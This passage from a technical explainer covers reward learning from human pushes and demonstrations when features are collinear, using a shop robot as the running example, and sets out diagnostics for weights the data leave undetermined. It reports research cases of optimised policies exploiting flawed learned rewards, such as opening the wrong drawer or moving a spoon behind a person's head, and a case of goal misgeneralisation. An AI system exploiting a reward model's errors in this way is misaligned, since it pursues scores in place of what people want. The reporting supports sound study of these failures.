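The rule compares changes in different features, so its result depends on how the features are scaled. Losey and colleagues normalise the features to have the same sensitivity. If an engineer instead divided height by a range of 1 m and distance by a range of 0.2 m, the change in height would be 0.20 and the change in distance 0.25. The rule would then ignore the lowering of the cup, and the robot would learn only that the person wants it nearer.

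The shortcut for Jᵢ also ignores correlation between the features. In the maximum-entropy model, the counterpart of Jᵢ is a column of the covariance matrix, which in the shop is (1, 0.95) for speed and (0.95, 1) for clearance. Suppose a push raises speed by 0.6 and clearance by 0.5. The products Jᵢ·Δf are 1.075 for speed and 1.070 for clearance, so the full calculation gives little basis for deciding which feature the person meant. The shortcut compares 0.6 with 0.5 and gives the whole update to speed.

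With a step size of 1, updating all the weights at once would raise the difference between the speed and clearance weights by 0.1. The one-at-a-time rule raises it by 0.6, which is a long move in the flat direction. This move is an improvement if the person wanted only more speed, but it introduces an error if they wanted both more speed and more clearance.

### Simulations and two user studies

Losey and colleagues first simulated a point robot carrying coffee, with features for path length, closeness to the table and distance from the person. The simulated person cared about closeness to the table (weight 0.5) but not about distance from themselves (weight 0). When the person's corrections were exact, updating all the weights at once and updating one at a time led to the same behaviour. In 100 further simulations, the corrections were noisy and tended to pull the robot towards the person's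 body. The robot then needed corrections at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all its weights, compared with 3.56 when it updated one at a time, because the person had to undo what it had learned about distance. The one-at-a-time rule is designed to handle the kind of error simulated here, so this result is little evidence of how often people make that error.

A study with ten people then tested learning from pushes on a real seven-joint arm. Depending on the task, the arm tilted a cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it. Compared with impedance control, learning reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the cost of the resulting path (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 and the impedance-controlled robot's at 1.7, but they did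 not find the learning robot more predictable. Each task had only one unknown weight, so the study could not test for unintended learning.

A study with twelve people compared the two rules. The robot's features were path length, height above the table and the cup's angle. In one task only the height weight was wrong, and in the other the height and angle weights were both wrong. Every participant did both tasks with both rules.

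| Measure | One weight wrong | Two weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of final weights with the true ones | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in cup angle | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Final error in height | One-at-a-time worse | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |
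| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The worse height error counts against the rule because it occurred in the task where people had only one thing to correct. It may have happened because the accidental tilt was sometimes the larger change, so the rule discarded the part of the push that lowered the cup. Losey and colleagues conclude that the rule is useful when people must correct several features, but that its value for simple corrections is unclear.

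Participants rated the one-at-a-time robot as better at updating what they meant to change (p = 0.031) and as needing less undoing (p < 0.01). They knew which rule the robot was using, and this may have influenced their ratings. The study used only three features, all easy to understand, and Losey and colleagues say that larger or less intuitive sets need more work.

### Learning less from a push that no feature explains

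The one-at-a-time rule always updates some weight, even if the person was correcting something the robot has no feature for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table.

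Their remedy is to measure how efficient the push was. For a given change in the known features, the robot finds the smallest push u* that would have produced it, and compares this with the actual push u. In Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, the resulting confidence is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

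where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the price the person puts on effort. A push that is barely larger than necessary gives a high β̂. A push with a large component that does nothing for the known features gives a low one.

Because people often change several features by accident, Bobu and colleagues compute β̂ separately for each feature. In the cup example, suppose the arm moves in proportion to the push. The squared size of the push is then 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.0425. Lowering the cup by 0.20 m needs a squared push of at least 0.04, which leaves an excess of 0.0025. Bringing the cup 0.05 m nearer needs only 0.0025, which leaves 0.04. The confidence β̂ is therefore 16 times as high for height as for distance, and the robot learns mostly about height.

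The robot uses β̂ to estimate the probability that the known feature explains the push, then multiplies the usual weight change by that probability. Calibrating this estimate requires recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers already know. Bobu and colleagues collected one push from each of 12 people, who corrected the arm's height, its distance from them or the cup's angle. The confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017). The researchers cannot yet automate the calibration.

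They then asked 12 people to correct a cup that was too high or at the wrong angle, with a robot that either had the relevant feature or lacked it. When it lacked the feature, the confidence-weighted update gave a lower final error in the features (p = 0.001) than the ordinary update, and the weights wandered less (p = 0.0025). When it had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they did not rate the robot as better at the task or at understanding what they wanted. These results fit the method, which avoids learning a false preference but cannot learn the missing one.

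The confidence measure can be wrongly high when a feature the robot lacks is correlated with one it has. Bobu and colleagues also applied the measure to full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm while keeping a cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from the person. From one starting position, no set of weights explained the demonstrations well, and the confidence was correctly low. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. One of these paths alone gave high confidence in the wrong conclusion that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the confidence, because the other paths did not avoid the laptop.

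The measure can also fail in the opposite direction. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature adds up the height at every point and so favours lowering it immediately. One such demonstration looked poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature. From all 12 demonstrations together, the robot identified the right weights. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot tell from low confidence whether a feature is missing or its model of how people behave is wrong.

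### Interpreting a sequence of pushes together

Sometimes a person makes one thing worse to fix another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms that carry a grocery bag between them towards the wrong place on a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the right arm to the left moves the bag towards the correct place but squeezes it. The person then pushes the left arm to restore the distance between the arms. A robot that interprets each push separately can conclude from the first one that the person wants to squeeze the bag.

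Neither of the other methods reliably prevents this. If the right arm moves 0.10 m to the left, the gap between the arms shrinks by 0.10 m but the middle of the bag moves only 0.05 m. Measured in metres, the gap changes more, so the one-at-a-time rule would update the weight on squeezing. Comparing how efficiently the push changes each feature doesn't help either. The smallest push that would narrow the gap by 0.10 m moves each arm 0.05 m inwards, and it is as large as the smallest push that would shift the bag by 0.05 m, which moves both arms 0.05 m to the left. Squeezing and moving the bag therefore get the same confidence.

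Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of pushes under each candidate set of weights. The score adds up the rewards of the trajectories after each push, counting earlier ones less, and subtracts a penalty for effort. The robot compares it with the best possible score for the same number of pushes under those weights. Someone who wanted to squeeze the bag would have no reason to restore the gap, so the pair of pushes counts against that preference. Finding the best possible score is slow, so the robot computes it in advance for each candidate.

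Nine people each corrected a pair of real robot arms in five episodes. The robot had to choose among three candidate sets of weights, one of which the researchers had told the participants to prefer.

| Method | Correct choice of weights |
|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 82% |
| Each push separately | 31% |
| Final trajectory only | 53% |

Guessing among three candidates would be right 33% of the time, so interpreting each push separately was no better than chance. The percentages correspond to 37, 14 and 24 of the 45 episodes. In an online study, 15 people corrected simulated robots with the arrow keys. With one robot, the final trajectory was about as informative as the whole sequence, because people could correct the path almost completely. With two robots, the sequence was clearly more informative. Choosing among a few very different candidates is easier than estimating continuous weights,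 and these results do not show how well the method would separate two nearly collinear features.

### What each method assumes about people

| Method | Ambiguity it reduces | Added assumption about people |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | Which of several changed features the person meant | They mean to change one feature at a time, and that feature changes most |
| Confidence-weighted update | Whether a known feature explains the push at all | They push efficiently for the change they want |
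| Whole sequence | Whether a side effect is wanted or temporary | They choose pushes that work together, and avoid needless effort and losses along the way |

The assumptions can conflict. A beginner who pushes awkwardly to lower a cup may change its height more than anything else. The one-at-a-time rule then correctly updates the weight on height, while the confidence-weighted update learns little. Someone who lowers and straightens the cup in one skilful movement breaks the one-at-a-time assumption but still pushes efficiently.

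Some pushes separate the features without any of these assumptions. In the shop, a person could hold the robot back in a wide aisle, which lowers its speed and leaves its clearance unchanged. Even the ordinary update would then change only the speed weight. Demonstrations designed to teach a single feature rely on the same principle.

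## What happens when speed and distance come apart after deployment

Suppose nobody holds the shop robot back in a wide aisle, and the engineer fits the weights to 50 ordinary demonstrations in which speed and clearance have a correlation of 0.95. The fitted weights are 0.9 for speed and −0.1 for clearance, while the demonstrator's true weights are 0.3 and 0.5. The fitted weights have the correct sum, but the difference between them is off by 1.2. About 9% of samples would have an error at least this large in the same direction. A check on the recorded aisles would not reveal the error, because both sets of weights predict almost the same choices there.

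One Saturday after the robot starts work, customers crowd around a promotion in the wide aisle. The robot could still drive through the aisle fast, with people close on both sides, or take a detour through an empty stockroom, where a rough floor would keep it slow.

| Run | Speed | Clearance | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, roomy aisle | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Slow, cramped aisle | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
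| Fast, close to people | 1 | −1 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| Slow, far from people | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

The true and learned rewards agree on the kinds of run the demonstrator showed but rank the other two in opposite orders, so the robot drives past the customers and loses 0.4 of true reward. Under the maximum-entropy model, the demonstrator would make that choice 40% of the time, but the learned weights predict 88%.

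The choice between the last two runs depends only on which weight is larger. The true speed weight minus the true clearance weight is −0.2, and the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.89, so about 41% of samples reverse the choice. If the features were uncorrelated, 16% would. Adding demonstrations from the same aisles reduces this risk slowly, to 24% with 500 demonstrations and 16% with 1,000.

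### The size of the error in a new situation

Let e be the learned weights minus the true ones. The learned reward of a run with features f is then wrong by e·f. When the covariance of e is the inverse of the information matrix I, as in the large-sample approximation,

variance of the estimated reward = fᵀ I⁻¹ f

Only differences between runs affect choices, so f is the run's distance from the average run. To compare two runs, one puts the difference between their features in place of f. For two standardised features with correlation ρ and n demonstrations, the formula becomes

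variance = [(speed + clearance)² / (1 + ρ) + (speed − clearance)² / (1 − ρ)] / 2n

In the shop, the standard error is 0.14 for the fast run with wide clearance and 0.89 for the fast run close to people. The two runs are equally far from the average, but the second has a larger error because the demonstrations rarely varied speed and clearance in opposite directions.

The formula covers only the error from a limited sample, not the errors from missing or noisy features. For the person who cared only about clearance, the true weight on clearance was 1, but noisy clearance readings led to learned weights of 0.28 on clearance and 0.68 on speed. The fast, roomy run then has a learned reward of 0.96, close to the true 1, but the fast run close to people has a learned reward of 0.40, although its true reward is −1.

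Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into a bound on lost reward in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They study linear rewards when the environment's dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to new states) change between learning and use. For small errors e, the loss in a new environment is about ½ eᵀHe, where H is that environment's information matrix. Their learner chooses probabilistically, as the maximum-entropy model does, and the loss accounts for the spread of its choices. In the shop, where e is (0.6, −0.6), the loss per scene is 0.018 if the correlation remains 0.95, 0.36 if the features become uncorrelated, and 0.70 if the correlation becomes −0.95.

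Villin and colleagues also prove that if the new environment depends on a direction of the weights that no training environment gives any information about, a bias remains in the loss however many demonstrations the engineer collects. They tested this on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Across 1,000 unseen environments, a learner given 100 demonstrations from one environment had a worst-case loss of 0.18, compared with 0.03 for a learner given 100 demonstrations split evenly over ten diverse environments.

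### Why planning favours overrated runs

The robot searches for the run with the highest learned reward rather than meeting new runs at random. The learned reward is the true reward plus the error e·f. In the shop, this error adds 0.6 for every unit by which speed exceeds clearance. A run can rank first because it is good or because the error inflates its reward, and a wider search includes more runs with inflated rewards.

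How much reward the planner loses depends on how freely it can combine speed and clearance. If it may choose any run up to one unit from the average, in any direction, it will pick a speed of 0.99 and a clearance of −0.11. It will predict a reward of 0.91 but earn 0.24, while the best available run would earn 0.58. If the layout instead keeps speed and clearance tied together as they were in the recorded aisles, and the planner may go one standard deviation out within that narrow spread, the same weights will lead it to pick a speed of 1.00 and a clearance of 0.94. It will then earn 0.77 out of a possible 0.79.

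The error can also go in the opposite direction. Weights of −0.3 and 1.1 have the same sum, but they would make the robot choose the slow stockroom (learned reward 1.4, true reward 0.2) even when a fast, roomy aisle is free (learned and true rewards both 0.8). The robot would be safe around customers but would deliver stock very late.

An overrated run can become more common even if it never scores higher than a good one. Luo, Xu and colleagues (*CriticHack*, 2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a neural network that scores video frames of the attempts. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, and openings of the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. When they trained on the simulator's record of success instead, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6.

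If training penalises departures from the initial policy, the best new policy multiplies the old probability of each attempt by the exponential of its score, much as in the maximum-entropy formula. An outcome therefore becomes more common when it outscores the attempts it can replace. Most of the initial policy's attempts failed with little progress and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it replaced them just as opening the right drawer did. A standard accuracy check did not reveal the problem, because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time but outscored a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. On a real robot arm, the rate of wrong-drawer openings rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, and to 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. Robometer's fault is in recognising objects and is unrelated to collinear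 weights, but the same selection mechanism applies to any learned reward.

### High test accuracy and failed tasks

Most experiments that optimise a confused reward and then measure the result use neural networks, so they apply to linear rewards only by analogy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained such networks with the pairwise comparison formula. They generated trajectories from an expert policy, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and used a known true reward to label 52,326 pairs of them. The test pairs came from new trajectories of the same kind. They then ran reinforcement learning on the learned reward and judged the resulting behaviour by the true one.

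| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (move an arm's tip to a target) | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding (bring food to a person's mouth) | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Itch Scratching (scratch a spot on a person's arm) | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones. In Reacher, the learned reward totaled 45.0 for the failing policy and 3.4 for the successful one, while the true reward totaled −42.7 and −5.6. The search had therefore worked, and the failures came from the learned rewards.

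In Feeding, the learned reward depended on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Nearly all the recorded spoons approached from in front of the face, where the two quantities differ only in sign and are therefore exactly collinear. Behind the mouth, the distance grows again, but the signed difference keeps changing in the direction that the network rewards, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Tien and colleagues confirmed this by computing the gradient of the learned reward with respect to each input, the closest thing to a weight in a network. The gradient for the signed difference stayed nearly constant, whereas in a correct reward it would change sign at the mouth.

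Reacher failed because of features that had no part in the true reward. The network's inputs included the arm's joint angles and angular velocities. In the training data, faster rotation went with slightly higher reward, so the network learned a small positive gradient on angular velocity. The arm then folded up and spun so fast that even this small gradient outweighed everything else in the learned reward. When Tien and colleagues removed these distractor features, performance improved drastically, and it fell almost linearly with the number they left in. Removing the misleading feature did not help in Feeding, because the true reward used it.

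Increasing the training data from 780 to 52,326 preferences raised the success rate from 0.06 to 0.60 in Feeding, but only from 0.00 to 0.01 in Itch Scratching. In a fourth task, where a simulated robot runs and the true reward depends on little besides forward speed, the learned reward was clearly wrong only with the smallest data set. When a reward depends mainly on one feature that the network receives directly, there is less of it to attribute to the wrong features.

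In Feeding, errors in the preferences made a learned reward more accurate on the training data but less accurate on the states the robot visited during reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues measured each learned reward's distance from the true one. On the training states, the reward trained on noisy preferences was closer to the truth than the one trained on perfect preferences (0.136 against 0.165), but on the states the robot visited, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). An engineer choosing between them using only held-out preferences would have picked the worse reward.

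Two obvious remedies failed. Tien and colleagues used a second network to estimate a penalty for leaving the training distribution and subtracted it from the reward, but the robot exploited errors in that network too and performed even worse. They also ran 50 rounds of collecting new preferences on the robot's latest behaviour and retraining. The robot still performed poorly, although test error stayed very low. They describe this second experiment as preliminary, and it doesn't rule out that better-chosen preference questions would help.

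### Newer experiments with deliberate correlations

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a correlation in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, whereas those Tien and colleagues studied arose by themselves. A simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. Within each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, and at test time the colours were swapped. The table shows the share of test pairs that an ordinary preference-trained network ranked correctly.

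| Task | Numerical states, training colours | Numerical states, swapped | Images, training colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Push | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Place | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Pull | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

A linear reward makes these numbers easier to interpret. If size and colour each count as +1 or −1, the training pairs fix only the sum of their weights. After the swap, the score depends on the difference. Equal weights would leave every swapped pair tied, more weight on size would rank them all correctly, and more weight on colour would rank them all wrongly. The networks that worked from images evidently relied on colour in Pick and Pull, and the one that pushed cubes from numerical states relied on size, although nothing in its training data required it to. Hwang and colleagues also varied the number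 of preferences from 200 to 2,000 per task in a version with two tasks. With more data, ordinary preference learning improved only marginally, as did a method that also used a written reason for each preference ("the cube is larger") in an extra training objective. Their own method, which trains the network so that the stated reason alone accounts for each preference, improved steadily and ranked 91% of the swapped Pick pairs correctly with 2,000 preferences per task.

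Which feature gets the credit depends partly on chance. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, gave an agent in a small grid world a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. Because a good run ends with the agent standing still on the goal, calm water predicts success. In a version with lava to avoid, ordinary preference learning earned an average return of 8.70 over five random seeds (standard deviation 12.83). Their method, which selects the most informative comparisons and ranks all the runs, earned 17.65 (standard deviation 1.97). They trace the differences between methods to how many seeds learned the wrong goal, and they call the statistical evidence for their method's advantage "not particularly strong".

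Correlations with colours and ripples are easy to notice once someone knows to look for them. *GIFT* (2026) describes a more general case, where the demonstrations cover only some of the possible states. The learned reward can explain every demonstration and still assign arbitrary values to states with objects that never appear in the demonstrations.

Bad behaviour after deployment does not prove that the weights are wrong, however. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a video game with the correct reward, which was for reaching a coin. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agents generally ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The shop robot could fail in the same way even with the true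 weights of 0.3 and 0.5, if the engineer trained its policy only in aisles where the fast route was also the roomy one and never let it replan.

### When the correlation stays the same

If the shop never changes, the split between the two weights does little harm. The table shows how often the learned weights (0.9, −0.1) and the true weights rank two randomly chosen runs in opposite orders when the features are jointly normal with unit variances.

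| Correlation after deployment | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 0 | 36% |
| −0.5 | 49% |
| −0.95 | 78% |

At 0.95, the person would have had little preference within most of the pairs in the 8%. The harm also grows gradually, so a modest change in layout is no cause for alarm.

Ordinary regression shows the same pattern. Dormann, Elith and colleagues (2012), in *Collinearity*, simulated 4,000 data sets of the kind that ecologists use and tested 23 ways of fitting them. When the relation among the predictors stayed the same in the test data or changed slightly, prediction error did not grow with the strength of the collinearity. When the relation disappeared, errors rose and became much more variable. Villin and colleagues found the same with rewards. Across environments that all reveal the same information about the reward, learning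 in only one of them was no disadvantage. An earlier paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), offers a reason. Each environment has a set of reward changes that have no effect in it, and the paper measures the difference between two environments by the angles between these sets. The angles are small when the dynamics are similar, so if an environment changes little, nearly the same reward errors have no effect before and after the change.

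This is a good argument when the correlation has a lasting cause. Dormann and colleagues note that strong correlations between climate variables tend to vary less over time, because one variable drives the other. By the same reasoning, speed and sideways acceleration will go together on any given bend. But speed and clearance go together in the shop only because of where the shelves and customers happen to be.

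When the environments were identical in Villin and colleagues' work, methods that copied the expert's behaviour remained competitive with those that learned a reward. An engineer who can rule out change therefore has much less reason to learn a reward.

### Five ways to misread the weights

Even if the robot never leaves familiar aisles, a designer who acts on weights of 0.9 for speed and −0.1 for clearance could make at least five mistakes.

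The fitted weights make speed look nine times as important as clearance, although the demonstrator cares more about clearance. This ranking is wrong in the same 41% of samples in which the robot makes the wrong choice on Saturday, since both errors depend on which weight is larger. A designer who trusts the ranking may buy faster motors and a cheaper distance sensor. The noisier clearance readings would then shift even more weight to speed the next time anyone fits the model.

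A negative clearance weight, which appears in about 13% of samples for this demonstrator, suggests that the person likes the robot to pass close to people. If the designer treats it as a preference and relaxes the robot's minimum distance from customers, the robot loses its only safeguard that did not depend on the learned weights.

Alternatively, the designer may decide that −0.1 is practically zero and delete clearance from the reward. Refitting then gives a speed weight of about 0.8, and the demonstrations are 98% as probable as before, so the deletion seems harmless. But the reward is now the same for a roomy aisle and a crowded one. Later demonstrations in which speed and clearance vary separately could not correct this, because the reward no longer has a clearance weight to change. *Comparing methods addressing multi-collinearity when developing prediction models* (Leeuwenberg, van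 Smeden and colleagues, 2021) calls it arbitrary to exclude a collinear predictor without some prior reason. Dormann and colleagues advise renaming the remaining variable to show that it stands for the whole group, so "speed" would become "speed and correlated features".

A designer who has watched the robot squeeze past customers may instead raise the clearance weight by hand. Suppose the designer sets it to 0.5, the correct value, and leaves the speed weight at 0.9. The fast run close to people now scores 0.4 and the slow run far from them −0.4, so the robot still wrongly chooses the fast run. The change also raises the sum of the weights, which the demonstrations had determined well, from 0.8 to 1.4. If the reward also penalises distance travelled, the robot will accept detours 75% longer to reach a fast, roomy aisle. To keep the fit to the demonstrations while raising the clearance weight,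 the designer would have to lower the speed weight by the same amount.

Comparing people is just as risky. If two people both have true weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and each is fit from 50 demonstrations, their estimated speed weights will differ by more than 0.5 in about 43% of cases, compared with about 1% if the features were uncorrelated. The designer might label one person hurried and the other cautious, and give their robots different speed limits. The sums of their weights can be compared quite safely, with a standard error of 0.20 on the difference, but they cannot show which person is in more of a hurry.

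## Checking whether the data determine a weight

The engineer who fitted weights of 0.9 for speed and −0.1 for clearance cannot compare them with the true weights. But the 50 demonstrations and their alternatives are enough to work out which combinations of weights the data determine well, and this takes only a few lines of code after the fit.

### The information matrix at the learned weights

1. In each scene, use the learned weights to compute the probability of every alternative, and then the covariance matrix of the features under those probabilities.
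2. Add up these matrices over all scenes, leaving out any penalty.
3. Divide each entry by the square roots of the two diagonal entries in its row and column, so that the diagonal becomes 1.
4. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the rescaled matrix. An eigenvector with a very small eigenvalue is a flat direction.
5. Invert the matrix from step 2. The square roots of the inverse's diagonal are the standard errors of the weights.

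In the shop example, step 2 gives a matrix with 50 on the diagonal and 47.5 off it. Rescaling would only divide everything by 50, so the original eigenvalues are easier to read. They are 97.5 along the sum of the weights and 2.5 along their difference, a ratio of 39. With uncorrelated features, each demonstration would add 1 in every direction, so the 50 demonstrations give only as much information about the difference as 2.5 demonstrations with uncorrelated features would.

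Step 3 matters because eigenvalues depend on units. If the engineer recorded clearance in a unit 100 times smaller and skipped the rescaling, the ratio would be about 100,000. It would be 10,000 even if the features were uncorrelated.

Leaving out the penalty matters because many programs return the curvature of the whole objective, including the penalty. The L2 penalty with λ = 1.25, for example, would double the apparent information about the difference.

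When the features are exactly collinear, step 5 fails because the matrix has no inverse. EconIRL therefore recommends checking the rank of the matrix of feature differences before interpreting any weight. Some programs substitute a pseudo-inverse, which treats the variance along the flat direction as zero. In the altered shop, where speed always exceeds clearance by 0.2, the pseudo-inverse would give each weight a standard error of 0.07, even though the data do not determine either weight.

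### Rules of thumb that disagree

The variance inflation factor of a weight is its diagonal entry in the information matrix times its diagonal entry in the inverse. For both shop weights this is 50 × 0.205, or 10.3. The condition index of an eigenvector is the square root of the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the eigenvector's own eigenvalue. For the difference between the two weights this is √39, or 6.2.

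Textbooks and software manuals give thresholds for both numbers in ordinary regression. *A Caution Regarding Rules of Thumb for Variance Inflation Factors* (O'Brien, 2007) reports that researchers commonly treat variance inflation factors above 10, and sometimes above 4, as signs of serious collinearity. Minitab's *Multicollinearity in regression* uses 5. For the condition index, *Revisiting the Collinear Data Problem* (Callaghan and Chen, 2008) takes its cut-offs from an econometrics textbook by Gujarati. The CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/Collinearity* takes slightly different ones from a 1991 book by David Belsley, who helped develop the method.

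| Rule | Threshold | Shop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation factor, reported by O'Brien | 4 or 10 | 10.3 | Serious |
| Inflation factor, Minitab | 5 | 10.3 | Poorly estimated |
| Condition index, Callaghan and Chen | Under 10 weak, 10 to 30 moderate to strong, over 30 severe | 6.2 | Weak |
| Condition index, CBU statistics Wiki | About 5 to 10 weak, about 30 or more strong | 6.2 | Weak |

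With two standardised features, the inflation factor and the condition index depend only on the correlation, so the rules for them conflict. An inflation factor of 10 corresponds to a condition index of about 6.2. The index reaches 10 only when the inflation factor is about 25, and 30 only when it is about 225. Some programs also use "condition number" for the ratio of eigenvalues (39 here), while others use it for the square root of that ratio.

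The cut-offs for the index also come from a different kind of matrix, one that includes a constant term, which a choice model lacks. According to RDocumentation, its condition indices use explanatory variables that are scaled but not centred, so a feature that hardly varies around a large average looks collinear with the regression's constant term. In Callaghan and Chen's example with 13 variables, the strongest dependency has an index of 138 and accounts for 88% of the variance of the estimated constant term.

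O'Brien objects to relying on any threshold alone. In one of his hypothetical regressions, a coefficient with an inflation factor of 20 is 3.67 standard errors from zero, while in another, a coefficient with a factor of 1.25 is only 3.00 standard errors from zero. This is because the first regression has four times the data and explains more of the outcome. With 500 demonstrations, the shop's standard error would fall from 0.45 to 0.14, but its inflation factor would stay at 10.3. The standard error is therefore the number to check, and the inflation factor helps explain why it is large.

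Callaghan and Chen also describe variance proportions, which show which weights a flat direction affects. A weight's variance is a sum with one term per eigenvector, and each term is the eigenvector's squared entry for that weight divided by its eigenvalue. For each shop weight, the difference direction contributes 0.5/2.5 and the sum direction 0.5/97.5, so 97.5% of the variance comes from the difference direction. A common rule is to look for two or more weights with proportions above 50% on the same high-index eigenvector. If the robot had a third feature unrelated to the other two, that feature's weight would have a proportion near zero on the difference direction, and the engineer could still interpret it.

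### Profile likelihood

A profile likelihood fixes one weight at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and records how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum. The values that keep the log-likelihood within about 1.92 of its maximum form an approximate 95% interval. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) takes this cut-off from the likelihood-ratio test.

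If the engineer fixes the speed weight at 0.3, the best clearance weight moves from −0.1 to 0.47 and the log-likelihood falls by only 0.9. The interval for the speed weight runs from 0.01 to 1.79. Refitting the clearance weight is essential. If it were held at −0.1, the same change in the speed weight would lower the log-likelihood by 9, and the interval would shrink to 0.62 to 1.18, which excludes the true value of 0.3.

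The changes in the other weights also trace the flat direction. Here, the clearance weight rises by 0.95 for each unit that the speed weight falls. *Determining Structurally Identifiable Parameter Combinations Using Subset Profiling* (2013) warns that this method fails when several parameters can compensate for one another, as they might with ten features. The eigenvectors do not have this problem.

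In the shop example, the profile agrees with the standard errors because both calculations treat the log-likelihood as a parabola. The two can differ greatly when the demonstrator always made the same choice. Suppose that in six scenes the person chose between a smooth aisle and a rough one, otherwise identical, and took the smooth one every time. The likelihood keeps rising as the weight on smoothness grows, so no finite weight maximizes it. If the program stops at a weight of 5, the information matrix gives an interval from −4.8 to 14.8, which includes zero. The profile describes the six choices better, with a lower limit of about 1 and no upper limit.

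Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021), in *On structural and practical identifiability*, recommend profiles for this reason. In one of their examples from synthetic biology, the information matrix gave a finite interval for a parameter whose profile never reached the cut-off in one direction. They call a parameter practically identifiable if its interval is finite. Both shop weights meet this definition, but the engineer must still check whether each interval is narrow enough for the intended use.

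### Refits and posterior samples

Another way to estimate the spread of the weights is to refit them several hundred times, each time on 50 scenes drawn at random from the 50 recorded ones, with repeats allowed. In the shop, about 41% of the refits would give a positive clearance weight, even though the original estimate was negative. The engineer should resample whole drives or sessions, because resampling overlapping pieces of one drive, like those in the Californian highway study, would make the spread look too small.

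Resampling fails to show that the data leave a weight undetermined when a direction is exactly flat. In the altered shop, plain gradient ascent from zero splits the credit equally in every refit, so the speed weight's standard deviation would be only 0.07. A penalty similarly hides the spread.

Refitting from different starting points without a penalty reveals an exactly flat direction in the likelihood, because the refits end at different weights with the same log-likelihood. With a correlation of 0.95, however, the likelihood has a single peak, and every start that runs to convergence ends at weights of 0.9 and −0.1. Agreement between starts therefore rules out an exactly flat direction but does not show that the weights are precise.

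Posterior samples trace the whole ridge, even when it is asymmetric, but they also reflect the prior, so the engineer can compare the prior and posterior widths along each eigenvector. With a prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight, the shop demonstrations reduce the standard deviation of the weights' sum from 1.41 to 0.14, but that of their difference only to 0.76.

*Joining Forces of Bayesian and Frequentist Methodology* (Raue, Kreutz and colleagues, 2012) shows how samples can mislead. It compares posterior samples with a profile of the same posterior for a model of a hormone binding to cells. The profile of one weakly determined parameter peaked near 0.016, but most samples lay above 1, on a plateau where the fit was slightly worse but many more parameter values were possible. When the researchers added data, the samples moved close to the original peak. Wieland and colleagues add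 that an informative prior can make sampling run smoothly while hiding that the data do not determine a parameter, and that such a prior should come from real prior knowledge.

Refitting without a feature can also show that another one stands in for it.

| Features removed | Fall in log-likelihood | Remaining weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | 0.02 | Speed 0.81 |
| Speed | 1.97 | Clearance 0.76 |
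| Both | 16.2 | None |

Removing both clearance and speed makes the demonstrations about 11 million times less probable, although removing clearance alone suggests that it is useless. Removing only speed changes the clearance weight from −0.1 to 0.76. The engineer should therefore check the effect of removing correlated features together as well as one at a time.

### Held-out demonstrations and probe scenes

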